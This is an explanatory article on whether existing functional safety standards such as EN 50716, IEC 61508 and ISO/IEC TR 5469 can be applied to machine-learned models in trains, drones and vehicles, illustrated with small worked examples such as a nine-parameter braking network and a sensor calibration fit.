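# Applying existing safety standards to machine-learned models: verifying the model or extracting what it learned

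## What safety standards ask of software, and what training produces

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples include a train that brakes automatically when something blocks the track and a press that stops when a hand enters. Engineers build such systems under standards that prescribe a safety lifecycle, an ordered set of steps, documents and checks running from the first hazard analysis until the system leaves service. The software standards were developed around programs that people write line by line. With a machine-learned model, people choose the form of a formula, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers in it from examples. Engineers who want to use such a model in a safety function have to find out how much of the existing lifecycle still works for it and what can replace the rest.

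Safety engineering follows much the same steps across industries. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, outlines them. Engineers first look for hazards and judge how likely and how bad each one is. They then choose measures against the hazards, turn those measures into safety requirements, design and build the system, and check the result. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

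The hazard analysis has to cover the whole function, because the same kind of error can be harmless in one case and fatal in another. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues give a simplified obstacle detector as an example in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a paper from the French rail safety authority. A camera films the track ahead, and a learned classifier reports no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke it goes to the highest speed allowed, presumably to get clear of a fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock is therefore harmless, since the train stops either way, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train speed up towards them.

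Safety standards require more rigorous development for functions whose failure carries more risk, and engineers express the required rigour as an integrity level. Industry and rail use the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), car makers the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and aircraft makers the Development Assurance Level (DAL). The European standard for rail software, EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), has five levels, with Basic Integrity at the bottom and SIL 1 to SIL 4 above it.

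Hardware can fail at random, at a rate engineers can estimate, but software faults are always systematic. Once someone introduces a fault into a program, the same circumstances will trigger it again. CENELEC concedes in the introduction to the standard that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety-related software. A software integrity level therefore specifies which development techniques people have to use, on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer faults. Even if a learned model performs very well in trials, there may be no way to show that anyone used those techniques to develop it.

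### One requirement, down to the code and back up

Engineers often draw the lifecycle as a V, with specification and design on the left arm, code at the bottom, and tests on the right arm. Each level of testing checks the specification or design at the level opposite. CENELEC does not require projects to use the V, but its binding clauses assume a linear sequence of this kind.

For example, a train's sensors might report its closing speed v and distance d to an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The software returns a braking demand from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). The hazard is a collision, and one safety requirement might read: when v is at least 0.8 and d is at most 0.2, the braking demand shall be at least 0.5.

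A requirements manager enters that sentence in the software requirements specification. A designer assigns it to one component of the software and describes the algorithm there. An implementer writes the code:

`if v >= 0.8 and d <= 0.2: demand = max(demand, 0.5)`

On the way down, people also write the test specifications for the way up: overall tests alongside the requirements, integration tests alongside the architecture, and component tests alongside the component design. Every document records where its contents came from, so that an assessor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests of that code. This traceability must work in both directions, so each requirement must lead to something that fulfils it, and everything in the software must have a requirement behind it. If developers cannot trace some object adequately, CENELEC requires them to demonstrate that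 it has no bearing on the safety or integrity of the system.

To verify the code, a reviewer first reads it and compares it with the component design. This is practical because CENELEC requires source code to be "readable, understandable and testable". The next step is static analysis, which examines the program without running it. Control flow analysis checks for code that can never run, and data flow analysis checks for variables that the program reads before assigning them a value.

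Then the tester runs the component. Structural coverage measures how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised, and the braking line shows why the stricter measures exist. One test with v = 0.9 and d = 0.1 executes the statement. A second, with v = 0.3 and d = 0.7, takes the other branch, where the condition is false. If the implementer had typed `or` instead of `and`, both tests would still pass. The error shows only when one half of the condition is true and the other false, as with v = 0.9 and d = 0.7, where the faulty line brakes hard for an obstacle that is still far off. Compound condition coverage, which looks inside conditions joined by AND or OR, is designed to catch such errors.

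Further up the right arm, testers join the components together, run them on the target hardware and test the complete software against its requirements. Validation comes at the top. The National Academies draw the usual distinction that engineers verify that they built the system correctly and validate that they built the right system. The braking line passes verification if the code matches the figures 0.8 and 0.2. If trains also hit things at v = 0.7, the requirement was wrong, and validation should reveal this. The validator must not be the designer or the implementer, and the software goes into operation only after the validator has authorised it. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team also judges the whole.

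A few entries from CENELEC's tables show how the demands rise with the level.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Static analysis of components | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof for components | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
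| Statement coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branch coverage | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to record the reason for using something else, unless the project follows one of CENELEC's approved combinations. A "not recommended" technique is strongly discouraged but not banned, and a developer who uses one has to justify it in writing.

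### A network as a formula, and what training changes

A neural network is a formula that repeats one small step many times. The step multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and one more number, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The results of one layer of steps become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the multipliers and the added numbers, which are called the network's parameters, or weights.

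A network for the braking function can be small enough to check by hand. It takes the same v and d, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; v - d)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; v + d - 1)$$
$$y = h_1 - h_2$$

where y is the braking demand. Written out in full, the first line is max(0, 1·v + (−1)·d + 0), so it holds three parameters: 1, −1 and 0. The second line holds 1, 1 and −1. The output line multiplies h₁ by 1 and h₂ by −1 and adds 0. That makes nine parameters in all. Networks that read camera images have millions, but the arithmetic is of the same kind.

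For a fast approach at short range, say v = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the first sum is 0.7, so h₁ = 0.7. The second sum is 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, so h₂ = 0.1. The braking demand is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The requirement above is a demand of at least 0.5 in this situation, so the network meets it at this one point.

Where do the nine numbers come from? In supervised learning, as Boucault and colleagues describe it, the developer collects examples and labels each with the result it should give. The procedure runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the label and, where they differ, changes the parameters. Suppose one example had v = 0.9 and d = 0.2 with the label 0.7. The network's 0.6 is too low by 0.1. A common way to score the error is half its square, ½(y − 0.7)², and calculus gives the slope of that score with respect to each parameter. For the parameter that multiplies h₁ in the output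 line, the slope is

$$(y - 0.7)\,h_1 = (-0.1)(0.7) = -0.07.$$

Training moves the parameter a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter goes from 1 to 1.007, and the output for this example rises from 0.6 to 0.6049. Real training adjusts all the parameters together and goes through the examples many times.

That one small step has a side effect. The parameter multiplies h₁ wherever h₁ is positive, which is everywhere that v exceeds d. The output for v = 0.5 and d = 0.1 therefore moves too, from 0.4 to 0.4028, though nobody supplied an example there. In the hand-written program the 0.8 belongs to one requirement, and an engineer can change it with a fair idea of what else will change. A parameter in a network belongs to a whole region of inputs at once. (The braking network keeps its round numbers; the step only shows the mechanism.)

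Boucault and colleagues argue that this matters to a safety authority because the safety demonstration for a classic algorithm rests on rules that people wrote. If those rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the result will be as expected. A learned model also has rules in this sense, namely multiplying, adding and taking maxima, and people can check that code in the ordinary way. But the model can still be wrong when the code is flawless, because its output depends on parameter values that no designer set. Boucault and colleagues list several ways those values can go wrong. The chosen type of formula may be unable to follow the true boundary between, say, signals that mean "proceed" and all others. The training examples may not represent everything the train will encounter. Or training may settle on values that no small change improves, although a better set exists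 elsewhere.

For a learned component, the training examples largely take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software, and the National Academies state that the data specify what correct functioning is. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the model should give an output between their labels. Some learning algorithms cannot easily guarantee this.

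Training can also continue after the system enters service. A model that learns in service keeps changing its parameters as new data arrive, while a frozen model keeps the parameters it had on release. Under EN 50716, every change to the software sends the developers back to an appropriate phase of the lifecycle, and they must repeat all the later phases, so a model that changes daily would never complete the lifecycle. Continued learning also complicates accident investigation. Boucault and colleagues want investigators to be able to reproduce what the learned component did, which requires the component as it was at the time and a recording of its inputs. They leave open whether freezing the model before commissioning is necessary and sufficient for this. It isn't sufficient, since investigators would still need the recorded inputs, but it is hard to see how an existing lifecycle could accommodate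 a model that keeps changing.

Safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that the system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe across all its functions, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. Freezing a network meets the first requirement, because a frozen network is deterministic as a formula. The braking network, for example, will always return 0.6 for v = 0.9 and d = 0.2. The developer still needs an argument that the network's behaviour is safe for all the other inputs.

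### The objection in EN 50716

CENELEC explains its "not recommended" in a non-binding annex. The lifecycle breaks system requirements down into software requirements, then architecture, then components, with verification at each step. Machine learning does not fit this process because no such chain leads from the requirements to the trained parameters. CENELEC still applies the standard to building the untrained model and writing the training algorithm, which are conventional software engineering. If the application has to meet a given SIL, the developer must produce that software under the standard's relevant requirements. The established techniques still apply, but they need additions.

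Clause C.3.3 then lists four challenges. CENELEC calls them hard, by which it means that in 2023, before the 2026 draft amendment, no one could yet be confident that any technique, existing or under development, would solve them.

1. The training data must be complete and accurate enough. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can write the requirements out as truth tables or logic, so the examples have to include enough cases to make an unrepresented situation sufficiently unlikely in practice.
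2. Somebody must verify the trained software. CENELEC holds that its structure is "not visible/analysable", so that nobody can know what coverage the tests achieve or fall back on static analysis to supplement them.
3. Somebody must validate a function that the algorithm has only approximated statistically. The attraction of learning is that the model generalises to cases nobody specified, and for those cases it is hard to check that it "has learned the correct function".
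4. Small changes to an input can completely change the model's answer, as when a slightly altered picture lands in a different category. CENELEC puts this down partly to missing causality, since the algorithm supplies statistical correlations and no causal relations.

Inside a frozen network, the input determines the output exactly, but there may be no causal link in the world between the feature the network relies on and the thing it is supposed to recognise. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Test pictures in which bears also tended to appear in snow would not have revealed the problem.

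Whether the rest of the lifecycle can proceed depends on the claim about visibility, which can be read in two ways. The literal reading, that people cannot see or analyse the structure of trained software, is false for a developer who has the model. All nine parameters of the braking network are printed above, and the parameters of a much larger frozen network are also numbers in a file. Analysis is possible too. For example, the first line of the braking network shows that h₁ is zero whenever the distance figure exceeds the speed figure.

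On the other reading, the objection is that a person can read every weight and still not learn which requirement it serves. This is the serious version of the objection, and it is correct. The requirement about hard braking contains the numbers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, none of which appears in the network, although the network satisfies the requirement at the point computed above. No subset of the nine parameters deals only with fast approaches at short range, because the same parameters also deal with slow ones. CENELEC's provision for untraceable objects does not help, since the developer would have to show that the weights have no bearing on safety, and they are the only reason the train brakes. The clause on special cases such as prototyped software is somewhat more promising. It allows traceability to come after the code exists, provided that verification and validation are shown to be as effective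 as they would have been with traceability throughout. CENELEC did not write that clause for networks, but it does state what a substitute would have to achieve.

Code coverage is very easy to demonstrate for the program that runs the braking network, although earlier in the annex CENELEC says only that coverage is "not easy" to demonstrate. Suppose that the implementer codes each maximum as a branch. The input v = 0.9, d = 0.2 makes both sums positive, and the input v = 0.1, d = 0.2 makes both negative. These two tests execute every statement and take both sides of every branch. The program has no compound conditions, and CENELEC treats branch and compound condition coverage as identical in such a case, so the tests meet one of the coverage options for components at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Static analysis would also find no unreachable code and no variable that the program reads too early. All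 these results would be the same for any other nine parameters that left each branch reachable, including parameters with which the network never brakes the train. Testing the branches of ordinary software tests its decisions, but a network's decisions depend mostly on its parameter values, which code coverage barely tests. Some coverage measures are designed for networks to address this problem, but their success is debatable.

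The IET reaches a similar conclusion from a practical perspective. Developers implement AI algorithms with methods so different from those recommended by conventional standards that they cannot show compliance with established good practice, and they will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments.

An engineer can make such arguments in three ways. The first is to keep the network and verify it as it is, by stating a precise property, such as a minimum braking demand over a range of speeds and distances, and proving it for every input in that range. Traceability to single weights matters less here, because the proof covers all of them together. However, the National Academies warn that existing methods handle only narrow classes of property and do not scale to large deep networks. The second is to extract what the network has learned and write it as ordinary software, such as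 a set of rules, a decision tree or a short formula, which then goes through the V like any other code. The new program may not match the network exactly, and a faithful copy will repeat the network's mistakes. The third is to leave the network out of the running system. Developers use it only to produce something, such as a table of braking distances, and check that product by means that do not rely on the network. If the network makes a mistake, they reject the table, provided the check is good enough to catch the error.

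## Deciding whether an existing standard can be applied

Which of these routes is worth taking depends partly on how much of the existing standard still applies to the model. In 2024, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence published a procedure for working this out, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The committee's main reference was IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, from which several industries have derived their own. Its third part, IEC 61508-3, covers software. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), the committee worked in liaison with a task force from the team that maintains that part.

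TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outside bodies may still take such a document as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The engineer first asks two questions about each AI-based part of the system. One is what role the part plays in safety, which TR 5469 expresses as a usage level. The train examples below are illustrations.

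| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example on a train |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network sets the emergency braking demand |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs that a brake sensor is failing |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A network helps to produce the braking table the train will use |
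| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A network suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network drives the train, while a conventional system stops it in an emergency |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network announces stations from an isolated computer |

The other question is whether developers can show that the part has the properties safety requires. The answer determines the part's technology class. In Class I, developers can develop and review the part under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, existing standards cover only some of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, existing standards are insufficient and no known additional methods would reduce the risk enough.

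A Class I part can follow the existing standards at every usage level. At levels A1 to C, a Class II part can follow them only in part, and the developer has to assemble further requirements for the rest. For Class III parts at those levels, the committee knew of no adequate set of requirements in 2024. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the separation protects the safety function, and engineers already know how to build and check that separation. The committee's table allows the model to keep learning in service only at level D, and limits learning at levels A1 to C to offline learning during development.

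The classes apply to parts of a product, so one product can span several classes. The committee's example is a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Reviewers can check the libraries systematically under IEC 61508-3, so the libraries are in Class I. The trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

A neural network's class depends on what somebody has shown about it and on how much risk reduction the function needs, so an engineer can't look up "neural networks" in a list. The same network could be in Class II for a function that has to remove a little risk and in Class III for one that has to remove a lot. This follows from the definitions but is easy to miss, because the committee's table has no entry for the integrity level. The table's wording for Class II is also the same at every level from A1 to C, so it doesn't show how much less evidence a diagnostic aid needs than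 an automatic brake.

### Finding the additional requirements

For Class II parts, the developer looks for additional requirements using TR 5469's three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. Training is part of the second stage, and running the frozen model in service is part of the third. At each stage, the developer lists the properties the part should have, breaks each property down into topics, finds methods to address those topics and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. The developer then has to make an overall argument connecting these criteria to an ordinary test of acceptable risk, such as whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

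One of the committee's two worked examples is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each part of the scene. Other software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and checks it for a safety violation. If it finds one, the robot makes a protective stop. Only the network, which is at level A1, and the distances it produces need special treatment, because developers can validate everything else under existing standards.

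The committee names six properties for this network and presents its analysis of one, verifiability, at the third stage. The developer has to define what a correct output is for a given input, specify the range of inputs the tests will cover, relate the measured performance to the criteria in existing standards for safety sensors, and decide when verification is complete. The suggested criteria include accuracy measures for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and data sets, independently reviewed results, and stopping rules that the developer fixes in advance. The committee states that the same analysis works for the other properties, and on that basis puts the network in Class II.

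The definition of Class II calls for methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, so a developer has to show that the candidate methods succeed as well as name them. The robot example contains no figures for how accurate the distances must be or how many images the testers need. A developer could therefore fill in every row of the table and still have no reason to believe that the robot will stop for enough people. The committee does not supply an overall argument that the methods succeed, either for the robot or for its other example, a camera system in a car. An assessor should probably treat a claim of Class II as provisional until that argument exists.

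### When a known scientific relationship helps

Learned parameters can sometimes qualify for Class I, and TR 5469 mentions two ways. Engineers may analyse and verify the parameters after training, or they may extract the parameters, use them to extend general engineering knowledge, validate that knowledge, and then build something new on it. TR 5469 adds that the parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complicated for people to understand, analyse and verify, and that other approaches are then appropriate.

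According to the report's introduction, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete if a known and understood scientific relationship connects the quantities that determine a function's behaviour. The committee regards such a model's compatibility with functional safety requirements as demonstrated. Compatibility is hard to demonstrate when there is no scientific model to rely on, which may happen if the phenomena are too complex or too small, or if nobody can observe them without disturbing the experiment.

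A sensor-calibration curve illustrates the favourable case. Suppose a sensor measures brake pressure p in bar and returns a voltage u, and its physics makes the pressure rise in a straight line with the voltage over the rated range. A technician compares it with a reference gauge at 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts and reads 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 7.9 bar. The model is p = a + bu. Linear regression chooses a and b to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

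$$b = \frac{\sum (u_i - \bar u)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sum (u_i - \bar u)^2} = \frac{9.8}{5} = 1.96, \qquad a = \bar p - b\,\bar u = 5 - 4.9 = 0.1$$

where the bars denote averages. This counts as machine learning: the ISO/IEC definition of a machine learning algorithm, which Ladkin quotes, uses the fitting of a straight line as its example.

The fitted line misses the four readings by at most 0.12 bar. A flexible formula could pass through all four points and still be far off between them, for example at 2.5 volts, where nobody took a reading. A straight line cannot swing between the points in this way, so the known relationship adds information that the data lack. It also gives each parameter a meaning that an engineer can check. If the sensor's data sheet gives a slope of 2 bar per volt, a fitted slope of 1.96 is plausible, and any reviewer could see that 19.6 is a mistake.

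The curve belongs in Class I even if it is part of an automatic braking function, at level A1. An engineer can write a requirement that the error shall not exceed 0.2 bar between 1 and 4 volts, trace two constants in the code to that requirement, and test them against new readings. Knowing the science makes it feasible to demonstrate that the curve meets the requirement, but someone still has to do so. The line may bend above the rated range or drift with temperature, and a faulty reference gauge would produce a neat line in the wrong place.

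### IEC 61508-3, technique by technique

Annex A of TR 5469 lists how each technique in the tables of IEC 61508-3 applies to an entire AI system. The main distinction is between elements that are the same for every application, such as arithmetic libraries, and elements specific to one application, which in practice are the trained models.

Many techniques apply to both, including black-box testing (which checks outputs without looking inside), performance testing, failure analysis, impact analysis before a change and renewed testing after it. The committee also considers a modular approach and fault detection usable, although some techniques need reinterpretation. For instance, limits on software complexity would have to refer to the number of nodes, layers and connections instead of lines of code.

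Rules for programming languages and coding standards can be applied to the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models. Formal proof is possible to some degree, though hardly for a whole AI application. Structural coverage is still usable for the code that describes the model, but the committee accepts that it provides less information than it does for traditional code, and that covering the possible inputs adequately can be hard.

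The committee's example for traceability is the safety goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road. A developer can state this goal, but it is difficult to list all the forms a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. Existing standards for person-detecting sensors avoid part of this problem by breaking detection down into measurable functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance from a certain number of pixels or measurements. These requirements work whatever technology the sensor uses. Some of the difficulty with learned models therefore comes from vague goals, which would also be a problem for someone writing ordinary code.

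A few of the annex's entries are questionable. For example, the committee calls stateless design, in which software keeps nothing from one calculation to the next, inappropriate for AI. But the small braking network from the previous section is stateless, as is any frozen network of that type. The annex's scope is also unclear, because a note restricts it to Class I elements while many entries discuss models that the committee would place in Class II or III. For those models, the annex is best read as a list of gaps to fill.

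### A collision-avoidance network and a signal-reading camera

Suppose a drone carries a small network of a few hundred ReLU steps that takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and chooses a turn. If the drone turns automatically, the network is at level A1. If the network only advises a remote pilot, the engineer could argue for A2, though a pilot with two seconds to react may have little choice but to follow the advice.

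The class is also debatable. Geometry and the laws of motion determine where two aircraft will be if both hold their course, so part of the scientific relationship is known. But no law gives the best turn, because that depends on what the other pilot does and on how the designers weigh a false alarm against a near miss. Unlike the slope of the calibration line, the network's parameters have no individual meaning. However, the network has only a few inputs, and engineers can state properties such as "never turn towards an aircraft that is close on the left" and try to prove them for every input in a range.

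Even with such proofs, the network seems to fit Class II better than Class I. IEC 61508-3 gives the developer no way to judge whether the training encounters were representative or whether the proved properties amount to safe behaviour, so the developer will need additional methods for both. One could still argue for Class I by citing the committee's remark about parameters that engineers analyse and verify after training, and the fact that IEC 61508-3 already includes formal proof among its techniques. The choice of class matters less than it may seem, provided that the safety plan includes the additional methods.

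The developer can also move the network out of the drone. If the network only helps to produce a table of turns, and the drone carries the table, the usage level falls from A to B. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar view of AI tools in approved aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

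The third case is a camera that reads signals beside a railway line. No scientific law connects the colours of a few million pixels with a signal that means stop. The task is also hard to specify, because the signal may be half hidden by a branch, lit by low sun or meant for the neighbouring track. The closest example in TR 5469 is the camera network in a car. The committee lists seven properties for it, including whether it can cope with small disturbances and whether its input is the kind of data it was trained on. The committee finds methods for all seven and decides on Class II.

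A railway developer may not be able to adopt that result. Misreading a stop signal can cause a collision, so a function that relies on the camera alone would need a high integrity level. If the available methods can't support that level, the camera is in Class III for that function, and there is no known set of requirements to follow.

The system's designers could make safety depend less on the camera. The camera could read the signals used to drive the train, while a conventional protection system applies the brakes if the train passes a signal at danger. That would be level C, where a failure of the AI is not critical to the accepted level of risk, and much weaker evidence could then justify Class II. The camera would still affect safety indirectly, because the protection system would have to act more often if the camera misread more signals. The committee gives this kind of change in demand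 as its example of an indirect effect.

### Where each sector stood in late 2026

The decision procedure is the same in every industry, but an assessor will also be working with their sector's standard. The sectors had reached different points by autumn 2026.

| Sector | Established standard | How it treats learned models | Newer documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508 (2010) | An entry on AI, under review, that engineers read as advice against it | ISO/IEC TS 22440, in preparation |
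| Rail | EN 50716 (2023) | Not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Draft amendment of 2026 |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | No dedicated methods | ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 |
| Aviation | DO-178C | Assumes that requirements lead down to code | EASA guidance, in a proposed third issue; ED-324/ARP6983, a draft |

The entry on AI in IEC 61508-3 concerns only AI used to correct faults, and Annex A of TR 5469 records that it is under review for future editions. The successor to TR 5469 will be a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. This will be a considerable change for developers, because a specification, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements that an assessor can check. DIN's project notice for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, states that people should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards, so IEC 61508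 and related standards will remain the governing standards. Part 3, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The railway standard EN 50716 discourages developers most directly, with its "not recommended" entry in Table A.3. TR 5469 does not override that entry, but a careful classification under TR 5469 would be a sensible basis for the written justification that CENELEC requires.

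In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not really address a camera that misses a pedestrian only because its model is not good enough. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function working as designed, and it has an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI and safety, extends the approach of both standards to AI elements. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance before a full international standard is ready.

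SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, jointly published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that they found existing aeronautical standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that developers would need new means of compliance. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, relies on deriving code from requirements, as EN 50716 does, and EASA, like CENELEC, sees difficulty in applying that approach to learned systems.

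EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of activities covering the steps between the requirements and the finished model. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* describes these activities for AI that assists people. The applicant plans the process, sets requirements, manages the data, and controls and verifies the training. The applicant must then implement the trained model on its target platform, verify it again there, and verify the requirements of the larger system. Traditional assurance still applies to the rest of the system.

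None of this was final by the autumn of 2026. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026. In November 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The industry standard for learned systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the discussion of use cases are due six months later.

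### Extending the old lifecycle or starting a new one

TR 5469 describes it as reasonable to start from a traditional safety lifecycle and adapt it to AI. A function needs the same level of safety whichever technology performs it, and the existing standards still apply to the conventional parts of the system. Several of those standards already allow developers to tailor the lifecycle to the technology. For example, the V-model can accommodate repeated training if developers revalidate the system after each round.

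Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They hold that the established methods for assuring traditional software are "not applicable to ML components" because ML development follows a completely different lifecycle. Collecting and augmenting data, choosing a type of model and training it have no counterpart in ordinary programming. Their alternative, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is meant mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples.

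AMLAS has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a system that recognises road signs for a self-driving car.

1. The engineers establish what the component does in the car, where the car will drive and which hazards the component can contribute to. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is one possible failure.
2. They translate the car's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component and argue that the two are equivalent.
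3. They set requirements for the data and show that the training, validation and test sets meet them.
4. They train the model and justify how they did it.
5. They verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. They show that the component still meets the car's safety requirements once it is part of the car.

If verification shows that the model fails in certain conditions, the engineers may have to return to earlier stages to revise the requirements and collect more data. Each stage contributes to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe to operate in a stated context. AMLAS supplies templates for these arguments, and the engineers fill in the claims and evidence for their own system.

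The reason Paterson and colleagues give supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. If training involves activities that the old methods never covered, those methods are insufficient, but some may still be useful, and Annex A of TR 5469 lists dozens that are. AMLAS takes its initial requirements from ordinary hazard analysis, and the safety case is an established method from industries such as nuclear power and rail. For the brake-pressure sensor, the claim is wrong, since a conventional review of two constants covers most of what needs checking. The claim is much closer to true for the camera that reads signals, because almost everything that matters there depends on the data.

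A developer who extends an old lifecycle may meet requirements that no longer mean anything, such as full branch coverage of a network's code, while one who adopts a new lifecycle may drop some of the old requirements without having to explain why. Starting from the old list of techniques seems preferable because each technique that no longer works leaves a visible gap. Evidence from AMLAS could fill many of those gaps for a Class II component.

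### Ladkin's objection about adaptive control

Ladkin raises a different objection, that TR 5469 has the wrong picture of an AI system. The text he quotes describes AI as a model, which holds knowledge, combined with an algorithm, which queries the model to produce something like a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle. According to the quoted text, the algorithm resembles a software library, has no functional safety role of its own and can often be treated in the ordinary way under IEC 61508.

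Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to steer a vehicle and adjusts itself to changes. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with such a system in the early 2000s, partly so that the pilot could keep normal control after losing some control surfaces. The controller receives a fixed set of information about the aircraft and its surroundings and issues commands to the control surfaces, without querying an oracle. It contains the neural network itself, and a wrong command from it can cause harm. If the controller is the "algorithm", hardly anything in the description fits. Ladkin concludes that publishing TR 5469 will not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

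The published text of TR 5469 answers part of this objection, because its wording differs from the passages that Ladkin quotes. It now distinguishes the model, which is the formula that does the computing, from the parameters, which hold the knowledge. TR 5469 no longer says that the algorithm plays no functional safety role, and it says that functional safety depends on both the model and the parameters. A frozen neural controller fits this description well, since everything it has learned about flying is in its parameters. Ladkin's point about predictions is not very strong, since he admits that the report mentions a prediction only as an example of an output.

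His conclusion still holds for a controller that continues to learn in flight, because the committee's table permits only offline learning from level A1 to level C. A frozen controller also raises a difficulty that the three-stage principle does not cover. According to a note to the principle, its diagram does not show the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions. In such a loop, each command changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the controller's next input. Ladkin suggests that an adaptive controller has to be accurate on all inputs in its operational envelope, but small errors can accumulate around a loop even when each one looks acceptable. The engineer therefore has to work out the permitted error from the behaviour of the whole aircraft before writing it into a requirement for the network.

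## Writing requirements for a learned function and testing against them

A permitted error is useful only if somebody can check the network against it. Engineers therefore try to write each safety requirement as a property, a precise statement about the model's outputs for a stated set of inputs. They can then establish the property with a proof or refute it with a single counterexample. Some requirements are easy to write this way, but nobody knows how to do it for others, including some of the most important.

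### Requirements that fit a formula

Let y(v, d) be the demand that the small braking network computes from the closing speed v and the distance d. Four kinds of requirement are easy to state for y.

- An output bound limits the demand over a region of inputs. The original safety requirement is of this kind: y(v, d) ≥ 0.5 whenever v ≥ 0.8 and d ≤ 0.2. So is the more basic condition that 0 ≤ y(v, d) ≤ 1 for every v and d between 0 and 1, since a braking demand outside that range has no meaning.
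- Monotonicity fixes the direction in which the output may move. At the same distance, a faster approach must never reduce the braking, so y(v′, d) ≥ y(v, d) whenever v′ ≥ v.
- Stability limits the effect of small input changes. If v and d each change by at most 0.01, perhaps because of sensor noise, the demand must change by at most 0.05.
- Agreement with a reference table keeps the network close to values that engineers already trust. If the railway's own braking calculations give a demand for 100 combinations of speed and distance, the network must come within 0.05 of each one.

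Testers can fully check the table requirement by running the network 100 times. The other requirements apply to every value in a range, and with ordinary 32-bit numbers there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of v and d. Tests can find violations of such a requirement, but they can't realistically show that there are none. Engineers therefore try to prove that a network meets these requirements, as they have for a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

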